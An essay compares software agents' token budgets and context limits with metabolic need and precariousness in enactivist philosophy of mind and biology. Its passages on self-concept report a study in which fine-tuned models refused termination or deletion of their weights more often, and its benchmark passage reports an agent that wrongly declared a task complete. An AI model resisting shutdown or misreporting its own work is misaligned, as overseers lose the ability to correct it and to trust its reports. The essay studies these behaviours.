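# Token budgets, compute costs and context limits compared with metabolic need

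## What software agents run on, and what enactivists ask of a mind

A software agent here means a language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly while it works through a task. Each call uses tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Providers charge by the token, so the operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent and pays for it, usually caps how many it can use, and the agent can run out. Enactivism, a school of thought in philosophy and cognitive science, holds that minds belong to beings that have to keep themselves going against the constant threat of falling apart. Its basic example is an organism's need to feed. Agents and organisms are alike at least in that they depend on a supply and stop when it runs out.

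In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) report that 21 of 60 agent runs hit their token limit, and eight of those ended without the required file of answers. They gave agents workloads of several million items to label, far too many to put to a large model one by one. Each agent had 5 million tokens to build something that could do the labelling using less compute, such as a small trained model or an ordinary program. The researchers warned each agent in the prompt that the run would stop at the limit, and gave it a tool to check its balance. In one run, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had to extract attributes such as material from Amazon product listings. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning includes the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget". The agent then launched a script that sent thousands of listings to the model in sequence, which soon used up the budget and ended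 the run.

What happened to that agent resembles starving in that the supply ran out and the activity stopped, but the resemblance is otherwise weak. A starving animal gradually weakens, whereas the model computed its last token by the same arithmetic as its first. The limit was also a setting that people could switch off. Sonthalia and colleagues later repeated all 21 runs with the cut-off disabled, and some agents did far better. The average score of Anthropic's Opus 5 at telling machine-written text from human text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A full budget also did not in itself help an agent. In another run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mistook a truncated view of a file for the whole file, answered 49 of about 2.6 million items, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent.

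These are short benchmark runs, but other agents run for months or hold their own accounts. Whether the comparison with metabolic need is stronger for them depends on how the system works and which part of it the word "agent" refers to.

### The agent loop and what it uses

The model at the centre of a software agent only produces the next token of a text. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe the steps for GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose design later models largely follow. Software splits the text into tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and replaces each with a number. The numbers pass through 96 blocks of fixed arithmetic, which produce a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. Running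 a trained model this way is called inference, while training is the earlier process that sets the model's internal numbers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these numbers, and the computation needed for each token grows roughly in proportion to how many a model has. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that reading a 1,750-token essay and writing a 250-token summary takes about 350 trillion arithmetic operations.

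The model retains nothing from an episode once it has finished. All the information it has to work with is in the text it receives, called the context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, keeps the notes, feeds the model text, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop, a set of tools, some management of what enters the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. A token cap is such a control. GPT 5.6 Sol exceeded its token budget despite instructions to watch it, and the harness ended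 the run.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness first loads the standing instructions and the list of tools, then assembles the context and calls the model. If the model calls a tool, for example to read a file, run a command or search the web, the harness runs it and appends the result to the context. If the context has then grown past a threshold, the harness replaces the text with a shorter summary, which is known as compaction. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer instead of calling a tool, or until it reaches a limit.

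Every turn therefore uses tokens, which take money and computing time. It also uses clock time (Sonthalia and colleagues allowed ten hours per run) and space in the context window. Unlike money, which is gone once spent, some of that space can be freed by summarizing the context.

An agent's token bill grows faster than its transcript because the model rereads the whole context at each turn. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after 50 turns, but the model has read 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 2.55 million in total. Providers reduce the cost by storing the intermediate results of earlier reading. In September 2026, a million input tokens for Opus 5 cost $5 when new and $0.50 when stored, while a million output tokens cost $25. Input still accounts for most of the cost of agentic coding tasks, which consume about 1,000 times more tokens than chatting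 or reasoning about code, according to findings by Erik Brynjolfsson, Sandy Pentland, Jiaxin Pei and their co-authors that Smith (2026) reports in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a technical work prepared with the help of several hundred agent runs, gives an unusually candid account of its token use. The 75 runs that catalogued the literature used 24.6 million tokens, excluding rereads of stored text, and only 0.43 million of these were output.

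### Weights, run and deployment

People use "the agent" to mean at least three things, and what ended when GPT 5.6 Sol's budget ran out is different for each.

The *weights* are the stored numbers that training produced. Neither using them nor exhausting a budget changes them, and they stop existing only when somebody deletes the last copy.

A *run* is one continuous episode of activity, from starting prompt to end. When a token budget cuts a run short, some record of it usually survives. Docker's agent software, for example, writes a "budget exceeded" marker into the stored session, so a run that has spent $0.0312 of a permitted $0.0300 leaves its history on disk.

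A *deployment* is the lasting set-up of instructions, files, tools, passwords and accounts that starts runs and outlasts them. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model from the configured agent in much the same way, and adds that one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. A deployment can also change its weights. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) starts from the observation that an agent can outlast a chat, a model version or the machine that hosts it.

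*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* illustrates how different running out of budget can be from failing to meet a metabolic need. On the evening of 1 October, an account hit its spending limit and 29 agent runs failed, 17 within seconds of starting and 12 in the middle of their work. The orchestrating program then launched new agents and told each one to complete its predecessor's partial file. Even if the failures are counted as deaths, the project could replace what was lost with a line of instruction. The deployment lost some time, but the weights were unchanged.

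Other divisions are possible. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways to frame an AI self, including the lineage of related models and the character the model presents. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. This entity is close to a run, or to a chain of runs that share a stored history.

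Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, give good reason not to settle the matter by asking the model. They trained copies of five open models on short statements about what "I" refers to, screening out any that expressed a wish or a value. Copies that had learned "I am this running process" refused a proposal to terminate the process more often than the originals did, by 52 percentage points. Copies that had learned "I am my weights" refused to have the weights deleted more often, by 45 points. These copies mostly accepted a shutdown when an identical deployment would continue elsewhere (74 per cent approval, against 18 per cent for an unrelated replacement). A few hundred kilobytes of text can evidently change what a model treats as itself, so its claim that an event would end it is weak evidence that the event would do so.

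### What enactivists claim

Enactivism has its roots in biology. In the 1960s the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana began to describe living things as circular systems, whose processes produce the components that keep those processes going. He and Francisco Varela later called this self-production autopoiesis. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build a membrane that keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch turned the idea into a theory of mind in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* explains that they and their successors see a deep continuity between life and mind. An organism is operationally closed, which means that each process in it depends on others in the same network and helps to sustain others. Because the organism has to keep that network going, some things are good for it and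 others bad, without a designer having to decide which.

In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) discuss Thompson's favourite illustration, a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which the sugar gets more concentrated, then swims straight. Sugar is a molecule with or without bacteria, but it is *food* only in relation to a metabolism that needs it. Enactivists call this sense-making. The organism encounters its surroundings as mattering to its own continuation, and in that modest sense it has a point of view. Thompson contrasts the bacterium with a cash machine, whose rules come from its designers.

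Barandiaran and Almendros apply this standard to language models. They hold that an agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, have norms that come from what it needs to stay in existence, and be the source of its own interactions with the world. They find that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. People and machines outside it keep it in existence, its goals come from training that others designed, and acting badly does not put it at risk of decay. They are less strict about the third condition, allowing that tools and loops bring a model part of the way to meeting it. They also have difficulty saying whether the system is the text, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, whose continued existence does not depend on what it computes or whether it computes anything.

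The argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs, so the great improvement in agents since they wrote doesn't affect it. Their claim that ChatGPT lacks precariousness is more open to question, at least when applied to agents, because an agent often has a budget it can exhaust, unlike a chatbot that answers prompts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) states that when a model writes that something makes it anxious, nothing in its internal functioning has changed. That too is questionable for agents, because although the weights stay the same, the sentence enters the context during a run and may alter what the agent does next.

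Some who start from Maturana's work do not accept the step from self-maintenance to a point of view, and Maturana's own theory does without it. Villalobos and Ward object to the step by comparing a bacterium to a candle flame. The flame needs oxygen and fuel to keep burning, while argon makes no difference to it. Nobody concludes that the flame seeks or values oxygen, so they question the conclusion that a bacterium values sugar. Enactivists can answer that a flame builds no boundary and does nothing to regulate its own burning, and many of them now agree that autopoiesis as first defined is not enough for a mind. Whoever is right about bacteria, a software agent that stops when its tokens run out is like a candle in that respect, so the stopping is not enough to show that the agent values tokens.

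*Metabolism* is the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build, repair and power itself, although the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished looser senses of the word. *Precariousness* is the condition of processes that would run down or stop if the network they belong to stopped sustaining them. The questions here are whether any limit on an agent's tokens, money, computing time or context does for it what metabolic need does for an organism, and whether such a limit could make the agent precarious. The answers may differ, because an agent that rationed its tokens well would behave rather like a hungry animal but could still depend from one turn to the next on a harness that it does nothing to maintain.

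## What metabolism does in a living body

People sometimes use "metabolism" for any use of energy, and in that sense a data centre has one. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes this loose sense from two stricter ones. Boden was writing about artificial life, a field that builds programs and robots that behave like organisms, and asked whether a creature that exists only inside a computer could literally be alive. Most of the properties usually listed for living things, such as reproduction and adaptation, look abstract enough for a program to have. Metabolism seemed to be the exception, so the answer depended on what the word means.

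### From energy supply to bodily maintenance

In its weakest sense, metabolism means needing energy to exist or to go on existing. This sense suited Christopher Langton and Tom Ray, two artificial-life researchers who thought that virtual creatures could be alive, because such creatures clearly stop existing when their computers are unplugged. Boden replies that the word normally implies more. An active volcano also needs enormous amounts of energy to exist, but it collects or spends energy only in a weak metaphorical sense, and it certainly doesn't budget it.

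A stronger sense of metabolism adds individual packets of energy. Each creature receives or gathers a finite amount, uses it to act, and dies when it can get no more. Boden found many programs that imitate this. In one that J. E. Doran described in 1968, a simulated rat has to choose between seeking warmth and seeking food. In others, an animal's energy level rises when it eats or rests and falls when it fights or mates. Some programs divide the total among separate drives, so an animal may have energy left for mating but none for fighting. In all of them, however, the energy level is just a number that the program raises and lowers, and the computer's electricity supply doesn't depend on it.

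A robot's battery can hold a real packet of energy. In 1949 the British neurophysiologist Grey Walter showed the press Elmer and Elsie, two small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a photoelectric cell and two amplifying valves, which made it drive towards moderate light and veer away from bright light. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* how Walter meant them to recharge themselves. He put a battery charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. A tortoise with a fresh battery would veer away from the lamp and stay out. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the tortoise would respond to the same lamp as moderate light and drive in. The charger would then hold it still until the battery was full, when the lamp would repel it again.

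Holland found no record that the full recharging cycle ever worked. The BBC filmed Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but somebody had almost certainly disabled its steering for the shot, and Walter admitted that most of the machines, on their own, would run out of power before they reached the hutch. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement had no charger.

The design is still instructive because a low battery directly altered the circuit that steered the tortoise, without a fuel gauge. A low token balance affects a software agent only if the number enters the text the model is reading.

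Boden accepts that robots like Walter's could count as alive by the standard of energy packets. She takes this as a sign that biologists mean something else by metabolism, since that standard leaves out how a body comes into existence and holds together until death, which is one of the main things biologists want to explain. Her strongest sense of metabolism is therefore using and budgeting energy to build and maintain the body as well as to power its behaviour.

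Boden argues that anything that metabolizes must be fairly complex. An organism cannot create matter, so it has to synthesize its own molecules out of what it takes in. Like every physical thing, it tends towards disorder, so it has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. If it could use energy only at the moment of collecting it, the first shortage would kill it. Storing energy is therefore a great advantage, but it requires further reactions to convert the energy into a storable form and release it later. All of these reactions are likely to produce waste, which the organism must neutralize or expel.

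### One cell, step by step

In a bacterium that lives on sugar and oxygen, proteins embedded in the membrane carry sugar into the cell, because sugar does not pass through the membrane easily on its own. A series of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, then breaks the sugar down. Some of the sugar's energy goes directly into making ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when it loses a phosphate group.

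The cell makes most of its ATP less directly. Electrons from the sugar pass along a chain of proteins in the membrane until they reach oxygen. These proteins use the electrons' energy to push hydrogen ions out of the cell. The ions flow back in through another protein, ATP synthase, which rotates rather like a waterwheel and puts phosphate groups back on spent molecules.

Boden describes ATP as a currency, because a cell can use it for many different jobs, and notes that life on Earth uses only three such currencies. According to biochemistry textbooks, an adult human body contains roughly 100 grams of ATP, and a resting adult uses about 40 kilograms a day. On those figures, the body recharges each molecule about 400 times a day on average, and its ATP supply would last less than four minutes without recharging. The body stores energy for longer in substances such as fat.

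A growing cell uses much of its ATP to build its own components. Proteins lose their shape or suffer chemical damage, and the cell breaks them down and builds new ones. Adding one amino acid to a protein takes the equivalent of about four ATP molecules, so an enzyme 300 amino acids long takes about 1,200, not counting the ATP needed to obtain the amino acids. Other enzymes use ATP to assemble new fatty molecules for the membrane.

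Metabolism makes the machinery that carries it out. The carriers, the sugar-splitting enzymes and ATP synthase are all proteins, and the cell built them with ATP supplied by earlier copies of the same proteins. Enzymes inside the membrane produce it, and they could not work without it. If the membrane leaks badly, hydrogen ions slip back into the cell without passing through ATP synthase, and most ATP production stops. *Biological Organization*, a short book on this approach to biology, adds that living systems also regulate this work, adjusting it to internal and external conditions to stay alive.

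When the sugar runs out, the bacterium first uses up whatever it has stored. ATP then becomes scarce, the pumps slow down, the cell stops replacing damaged enzymes, and the membrane deteriorates. Some species can avoid this by forming dormant spores. Other cells eventually reach a point where fresh sugar no longer helps, because the machinery for using it has broken down.

### Boden's verdict on virtual creatures

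Nothing in a computer program goes through this circle, according to Boden. She argues that a system does not metabolize by using mains electricity, or even by "assigning notional 'parcels' of computer power to distinct functions within the program". Metabolism requires a material body and a complicated balance of chemical reactions that produce that body. A parcel of computer power affects which part of the program runs next but doesn't build anything.

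Boden thinks the objection also applies to richer simulations. Her main example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game in which players raise small animals called norns. Each norn has a simulated brain that starts with 1,000 neurons, and a simulated chemistry of 255 substances whose reactions represent processes such as glucose use, poisoning and antibody production. Some players mourned their norns, and Steve Grand, the game's main designer, considered them primitive forms of life. Boden replies that a norn contains no actual glucose. Its chemistry models metabolism more fully than the energy level of Doran's rat does, but it doesn't build or repair any part of the computer it runs on.

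A program that Milan Zeleny published in 1977 comes closer to the circular process by which a cell produces itself. About twenty rules govern simulated molecules on a grid. Catalysts turn raw material into links, the links join into a membrane, and the membrane traps the catalysts inside and closes again after a break. The program models autopoiesis, the self-production that Maturana and Varela considered the defining feature of life. But neither they nor Zeleny regarded the program as alive, because the theory requires a living thing to produce itself in physical space.

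Autopoiesis is close to Boden's strongest sense of metabolism, because both concern physical processes that make and maintain a body. They differ mainly over the boundary. Maturana and Varela require a system to produce its own boundary, so a network of reactions in a test tube fails their definition because the glass, which the reactions did not make, contains them. They also hold that autopoiesis cannot pause without destroying the organism, while Boden allows that metabolism might. She prefers the term metabolism partly because Maturana and Varela treat all living as a kind of cognition, which she finds unnecessary and confusing. An enactivist therefore cannot use her argument that a virtual creature is not alive, on its own, to show that it has no mind.

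Boden also considers whether to drop metabolism from the list of requirements for life. Many biologists have added evolution to the list, although this oddly implies that a single lion, which does not itself evolve, is not a basic example of a living thing. She answers that evolution deserves consideration because it explains so much of biology, whereas no comparable discovery counts against metabolism, and biochemistry has made it look more central. The only motive she can find for dropping metabolism is a prior conviction that life is abstract organization, which is the point in dispute. Her reply is fair, but most of its support comes from organisms on Earth, all of which are chemical. Someone who already thinks life could take another form will say that biochemistry could not have revealed it.

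### Jonas on organisms and machines at rest

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued from metabolism that an organism has to keep going to exist, while a machine exists just as fully when it is switched off. He was already working towards this idea in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*. He writes there that a particle of matter is what it is "apart from its own doing" and lasts simply by continuing to be there. An organism's form lasts only because the matter that makes it up keeps changing.

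Di Paolo summarizes Jonas's mature argument in a review of *The Phenomenon of Life*. An organism is never identical with the matter in it at a given moment, so it has a kind of freedom from that matter. But it must always find more, so its dealings with its surroundings can go well or badly for it, which is where Jonas locates the origin of value. A machine may pursue a goal, but its purposes come from elsewhere and, in Di Paolo's words, "do not feed back into its constitution".

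Two of the tortoises from Walter's 1951 batch are now in museums, one in London and one in Boston. In 1996, engineers in Bristol used the London machine as the pattern for two working replicas. The machine had not needed to do anything in those 45 years to keep its structure, whereas a bacterium without food for that long would have broken down unless it had become a spore.

The contrast is harder to apply to a machine that secures its own power supply. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, considers the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the network at 400 kilovolts by matching supply to demand. The centre itself runs on electricity. If it failed, the country would black out, its backup generators would eventually run down, and it would stop. Its activity therefore helps to keep it running. Nave still groups it with the machines, because its transistors and copper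 wires do not disintegrate when the current stops, and it can resume work once power is restored. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable and irreparably fall apart without the activity they make possible. For Nave, the control centre depends on its activity only to keep operating, whereas a cell also depends on its activity to exist.

Critics have questioned both halves of Jonas's argument. The first half is that organisms persist by replacing their matter. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, examine a short appendix in which Jonas exempts DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals from metabolic turnover. The exemption is awkward because DNA is an important part of an organism. The second half, the step from need to concern, relies on what Jonas called inside knowledge, meaning that we recognize striving in other organisms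 because we are organisms and feel it ourselves. *Lived experience and cognitive science* objects that this is anthropomorphic and could put enactivism at odds with the science enactivists hope to reform. The objection doesn't affect the difference between a cell and a control centre, because anyone can observe what happens to each when it loses its energy supply.

Jonas and his successors deny that engineers could supply the missing concern by adding a component. Jonas asked whether a target-seeking torpedo was enough of a whole to have a purpose at all. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a robot with two extra inputs, labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect its behaviour, but Froese and Ziemke consider it metaphorical at best to say that the robot wants to drink, because the labels have meaning only for an observer. The same reasoning would apply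 to a line in an agent's context that shows how many tokens remain.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and their colleagues have tried to say what is special about the cell without relying on inner experience or on the replacement of every atom. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) begin by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change that uses matter and energy, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint acts on a process but stays the same over the period in question. For example, a pipe directs water without being used up, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being changed by it.

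An enzyme that stays the same during one reaction will deteriorate over hours or days. Over that longer period, its maintenance depends on other processes, which have their own constraints. In a closure of constraints, every member of the set depends on at least one other member for its maintenance and helps to maintain at least one other. The bacterium's membrane allows ATP synthase to work, ATP synthase makes the ATP that powers the enzymes that assemble fatty molecules, and these enzymes renew the membrane. The cell's organization is closed in this sense, although matter and energy constantly pass through it.

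This version accounts for DNA better because a molecule can belong to the closure without exchanging its atoms, provided that other parts of the cell maintain it and it helps maintain them. Enzymes repair DNA, and the cell uses DNA to make those enzymes. This version also explains why a loop alone is not enough. Each stage of the water cycle depends on the others, but Nave counts this as another case of activity depending on activity. She argues that the usual enactivist definition of autonomy, a closed network of precarious processes, misses the difference, and she builds her own account on closure of constraints.

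Some philosophers object that the definition is too broad and would include simple systems that nobody thinks are alive. Its defenders expect few such cases. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* argues that a system with closure determines itself, because its effects help produce the conditions for its own existence, and that this gives it a purpose of its own. The paper accepts that biological systems larger than a single organism may qualify, but considers closure outside biology very unlikely.

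### Where a token budget fits

A token budget seems to fit Boden's sense of an energy packet, a finite amount that the agent's activity uses up. Every token uses real electricity and costs real money, which is not true of a simulated rat's energy level. But the budget can reach zero while the data centre has as much power as before, so it is not a store of energy like a tortoise's battery.

Haueis and Colaço (2025), in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, note that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses close to 20 per cent of its energy. They argue that this demand for energy limits which kinds of computation a brain can carry out and guides how information flows through it. A token cap has a comparable effect when it makes an agent train a small model instead of reading millions of items itself. But a brain also needs energy to keep its cells intact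 when it has no problem to solve, whereas a model needs no tokens to stay intact when nobody is calling it.

To be more than a fuel gauge with a cut-off switch, a token budget would have to support the kind of maintenance Boden describes: spending tokens would have to build or repair the parts that obtain and use them, and those parts would have to decay when the spending stopped. Chips and disks do wear out, but technicians replace them, and the money does not come out of the agent's allowance. An agent that earned the money for its own tokens would help maintain its own supply. But like the grid's control centre, it could lose that supply through its own failure and still be there, undamaged, when somebody restored it.

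## What precariousness means and how to test for it

Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, calls a system's circumstances precarious when the processes that make it up would run down or stop if they lost the organisation they belong to, while the physical situation stayed otherwise the same. A bacterium's membrane is precarious because it falls apart in the same water, at the same temperature and with the same sugar outside, once the cell's chemistry stops renewing it. Destroying the membrane in a furnace would not show this, because a furnace would destroy most things. Precariousness in this sense is also narrower than wearing out eventually, which happens to everything made of matter, including computers and the copper wires in the control centre that Nave describes.

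A wine glass breaks easily, but it isn't precarious in this sense. It can sit on a shelf for centuries without doing anything to stay whole, and no process in it keeps another going. A candle flame comes closer. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, which presents the philosopher Mark Bickhard's work, describes how a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn. Its heat vaporizes more wax and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. If the flame loses its heat, all of this stops, even though the wax and air remain.

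### Taking the network away

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, turn the definition into a procedure. An observer picks out some processes and interferes with them one at a time. If stopping process A also stops process B, the observer draws an arrow from A to B. Unplugging an air conditioner shows this kind of dependence because it ends the regulation of a room's temperature, while turning down the thermostat only changes the temperature. A set of processes is operationally closed if every member has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member.

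In a cell, the membrane and the reactions inside it depend on each other. A closed set of processes like this can still need things from outside. Plants need the sun, for example, but the sun is outside the set because it does not depend on them.

Closure alone is easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson's example is the cellular automaton, a program in which the squares of a grid change state according to the states of their neighbours. A group of squares can keep one another stable, which satisfies the definition of closure. The second step of the procedure is therefore to remove the network and see whether each process stops. A process can have several supports, and if those outside the network are enough to keep it going, it is not precarious.

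Neither half of a software agent's loop passes the second step, because both have outside support. Each call to the model needs text to read, but that text can come from any source. If the agent's own writing disappeared, a new prompt from a user would be enough to keep the calls going. The agent's text grows through calls to the model, but a person or another program could also add to it, and what is already on the disk would stay there without any calls.

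Di Paolo and Thompson accept that the observer chooses which processes to look at, but reply that which of those processes depend on which others is then a matter of fact. That is true, but the choice can still determine the result of the test, as it does in the best-studied cellular automaton.

### A glider in the Game of Life

In John Conway's Game of Life, a square that is on stays on at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other square is off. Some patterns last. A two-by-two block never changes. A glider has five squares on, and *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) describes how it recreates its shape every four steps, a little further along the grid.

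The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used the glider for more than a decade as a simple model of an individual. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that gliders, and even blocks, meet Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis if the game's rule counts as their physics. This is a problem for anyone who hoped autopoiesis would pick out something lifelike, because a block never changes. The block also seems to pass the removal test. Each of its squares stays on because the other three are on, and would go off at the next step if it were alone.

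Di Paolo's discussion of a similar automaton, Bittorio, suggests a reply. If the relevant processes are the rules that update the squares, the pattern does nothing to enable them, and they would keep operating if it vanished. A block is therefore precarious if we count the states of its squares as its processes, but not if we count the rules.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and illustrate each with a glider. They argue that each type depends on which features are hardwired into a system's definition and which are emergent. Emergent features disintegrate without continual maintenance.

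Systemic fragility most naturally means that the whole system is fragile. At one stage of its cycle, a glider consists of a row of three squares, a fourth square above the right-hand end, and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. Switching off the fifth square destroys the glider. Within three steps, the other four turn into a beehive, a ring of six squares that doesn't move.

Processual fragility concerns the parts, and the removal test checks for it. Any of the glider's five squares would turn off at the next step if the other four were missing. A wine glass is fragile as a whole but lacks this kind of fragility, since half a glass lasts as long as a whole one.

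Thermodynamic fragility concerns the matter and energy that physical processes need to continue. A glider in the standard Game of Life doesn't face this danger, because the grid doesn't wear out and applying the rule uses up nothing in the game. It would face the danger only if the grid or the rule were no longer treated as given. In a bacterium, the molecules degrade, so the processes they carry out need constant renewal, and the whole cell dies when that renewal fails.

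A pattern that exists only in software can be easy to destroy and made of parts that need one another, while the machinery underneath runs just as well without it. A simple Game of Life program that updates every square does as much work on an empty grid as on one full of gliders, and the gliders do nothing to keep the computer powered. In a software agent, the weights and the harness are hardwired in much the same way. Mainly text emerges during a run, and if that text goes wrong, it can ruin the run without damaging the weights or the harness.

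Many programmers make the numbers in a simulation shrink over time. Di Paolo and Thompson think that such a decay function captures precariousness only partly. In an organism, whatever carries out the decay function would itself be liable to decay, whereas in a program the function is a rule that always works. They suggest that a full model may have to be a material system, and add that computers do not *typically* work like that, which leaves open the possibility that an unusual computer could.

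Other researchers apply the word "precarious" more freely to software. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* concerns automata in which a body has to form from low-level elements and then hold together under constant disruption, and it calls those conditions precarious. They are much harsher than the conditions a block faces, but disruption from outside mainly tests systemic fragility, and the automaton's underlying rule still needs no upkeep.

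### Registering the drift towards death

Precariousness by itself doesn't explain why an organism would do anything about its condition. Di Paolo points out that a system could produce itself for a while just because its surroundings happened to suit it, and then disintegrate when they changed. A system also either has autopoiesis (self-production) or is dead, so the original theory explains little about illness or fatigue.

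Di Paolo's remedy, first published in 2005, is adaptivity. A system is viable while it stays within the range of conditions in which it can continue to exist, such as the blood temperatures a mammal can survive. When an adaptive system comes close enough to a limit of that range, it distinguishes changes that move it towards the limit from changes that move it away, and it slows or reverses the dangerous ones before it crosses. It has to do this using only its present state, since the death it is avoiding has not happened. Adaptivity comes in degrees and can malfunction, which allows for an organism that is sick but still alive.

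The candle fails this test because it does nothing different as the wax runs low. *Pregnant Agencies* makes the same distinction, arguing that everything far from equilibrium tends to decay but only living systems actively work against it.

A software agent that can check its token balance can detect that it is approaching a limit. GPT 5.6 Sol acknowledged its budget in words, then launched the script that used it up. Even an agent that acted in time would be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense only if the limit were a limit of its own viability. A thermostat also corrects a drift towards a limit, but it doesn't meet this condition because a cold room wouldn't threaten its survival.

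### An idle cell and an idle balance

Suppose a cell has 100 units of energy stored and an upkeep of 5 units an hour, which is the energy it needs just to stay alive. If it does nothing else and takes nothing in, it has 100 − 5*t* units left after *t* hours and is dead after 20. (Real cells can often reduce their upkeep when they starve, so their energy would fall more slowly, but it would still fall.) An idle token balance has no upkeep, so a balance of 100 is still 100 a year later unless somebody has given it an expiry date.

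The difference also affects what each has reason to do. Suppose reaching food takes the cell two hours of swimming at 20 units an hour, upkeep included. The trip takes 40 units, so the cell has to leave within 12 hours. After that it stays alive until hour 20 but can no longer reach food. An agent that needs 40 tokens for a task will have the same balance whether it starts now or next year.

This arithmetic assumes that the cell dies at zero. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, object to that kind of assumption. An organism usually loses the ability to sustain itself well before it physically disappears, and the point at which this happens depends on how its processes interact. They built a model in which the chemistry determines that point.

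### The viability of a simple protocell

The model has two quantities. *A* is the concentration of everything that makes up the cell's metabolism, treated as one chemical, and *F* is the concentration of food. Two units of *A* can combine with one of *F* to make three of *A*, so the cell uses itself to make more of itself. The reaction can also run backwards, and *A* continually breaks down into waste. With Barandiaran and Egbert's constants filled in, *A* changes at the rate

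d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*

The first term is production, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. Production depends on *A* squared, so a cell with little *A* produces very little, while decay is proportional to the amount present.

If food stays at 1.4, the three terms cancel out at *A* = 0, at about 1.76 and at about 7.57. A cell that starts at 2 grows to about 7.57 and stays there, while one that starts at 1.5 shrinks to nothing. The survival threshold is therefore about 1.76, which results from the balance of the three terms and is not an input to the model.

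The survival threshold for *A* changes with the food supply, *F*. Dividing the equation by *A* and setting the rate to zero gives 0.075*A*² − 0.5*FA* + 1 = 0, which has a real solution only if 0.25*F*² is at least 0.3, so *F* must be at least about 1.095. Below that level, every cell eventually dies, however much *A* it starts with, though large cells take longer.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states into regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it is alive but will die unless conditions improve. In the *terminal* region, it will die whatever happens outside, for example because food can't pass through the membrane fast enough. Their use of "precarious" is narrower than Di Paolo's, which covers the cell even when thriving because the decay term always applies.

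Need can then be quantified. For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to viability before it became terminal. They call the resulting map the *normative field*. The need is zero in the viable region. It is small for a cell with plenty of *A* but little food, because the cell has time before it becomes terminal, and it grows steeply as *A* falls. Halting the decline immediately would take a food level of about 1.56 at *A* = 1.5, but 2.15 at *A* = 1.

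They next put the cell in a simulated body that swims and tumbles like Thompson's bacterium and senses with some error. They say the cell's behaviour follows its norm when the behaviour's effect on the food supply correlates positively with the normative field. Of three simulated cells, one swam towards food too slowly and died. Another started in the precarious region and turned away from the food at one point, but recovered in time. They call the region where swimming can save the cell *adaptive* and the region where it cannot *futile*. The idle cell with 100 units enters its futile region after 12 hours.

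In later work, Barandiaran used the same field to distinguish several kinds of failure. Swimming towards food too slowly is subfunctional, swimming away from it is malfunctional, and a movement with no effect on the need is nonfunctional. An engineer could classify an agent's handling of its budget the same way, but would first have to say what the budget was needed for.

Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge a serious limitation of the simulated cell. It responds only to food outside and not to its own *A*, so it follows its norm blindly, swimming the same way whether it is thriving or starving. By contrast, Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that some real bacteria are not attracted to chemicals that resemble food but that they cannot metabolize, even though the chemicals excite their sensors. Their behaviour evidently depends on what the food does for them as well as on what they detect.

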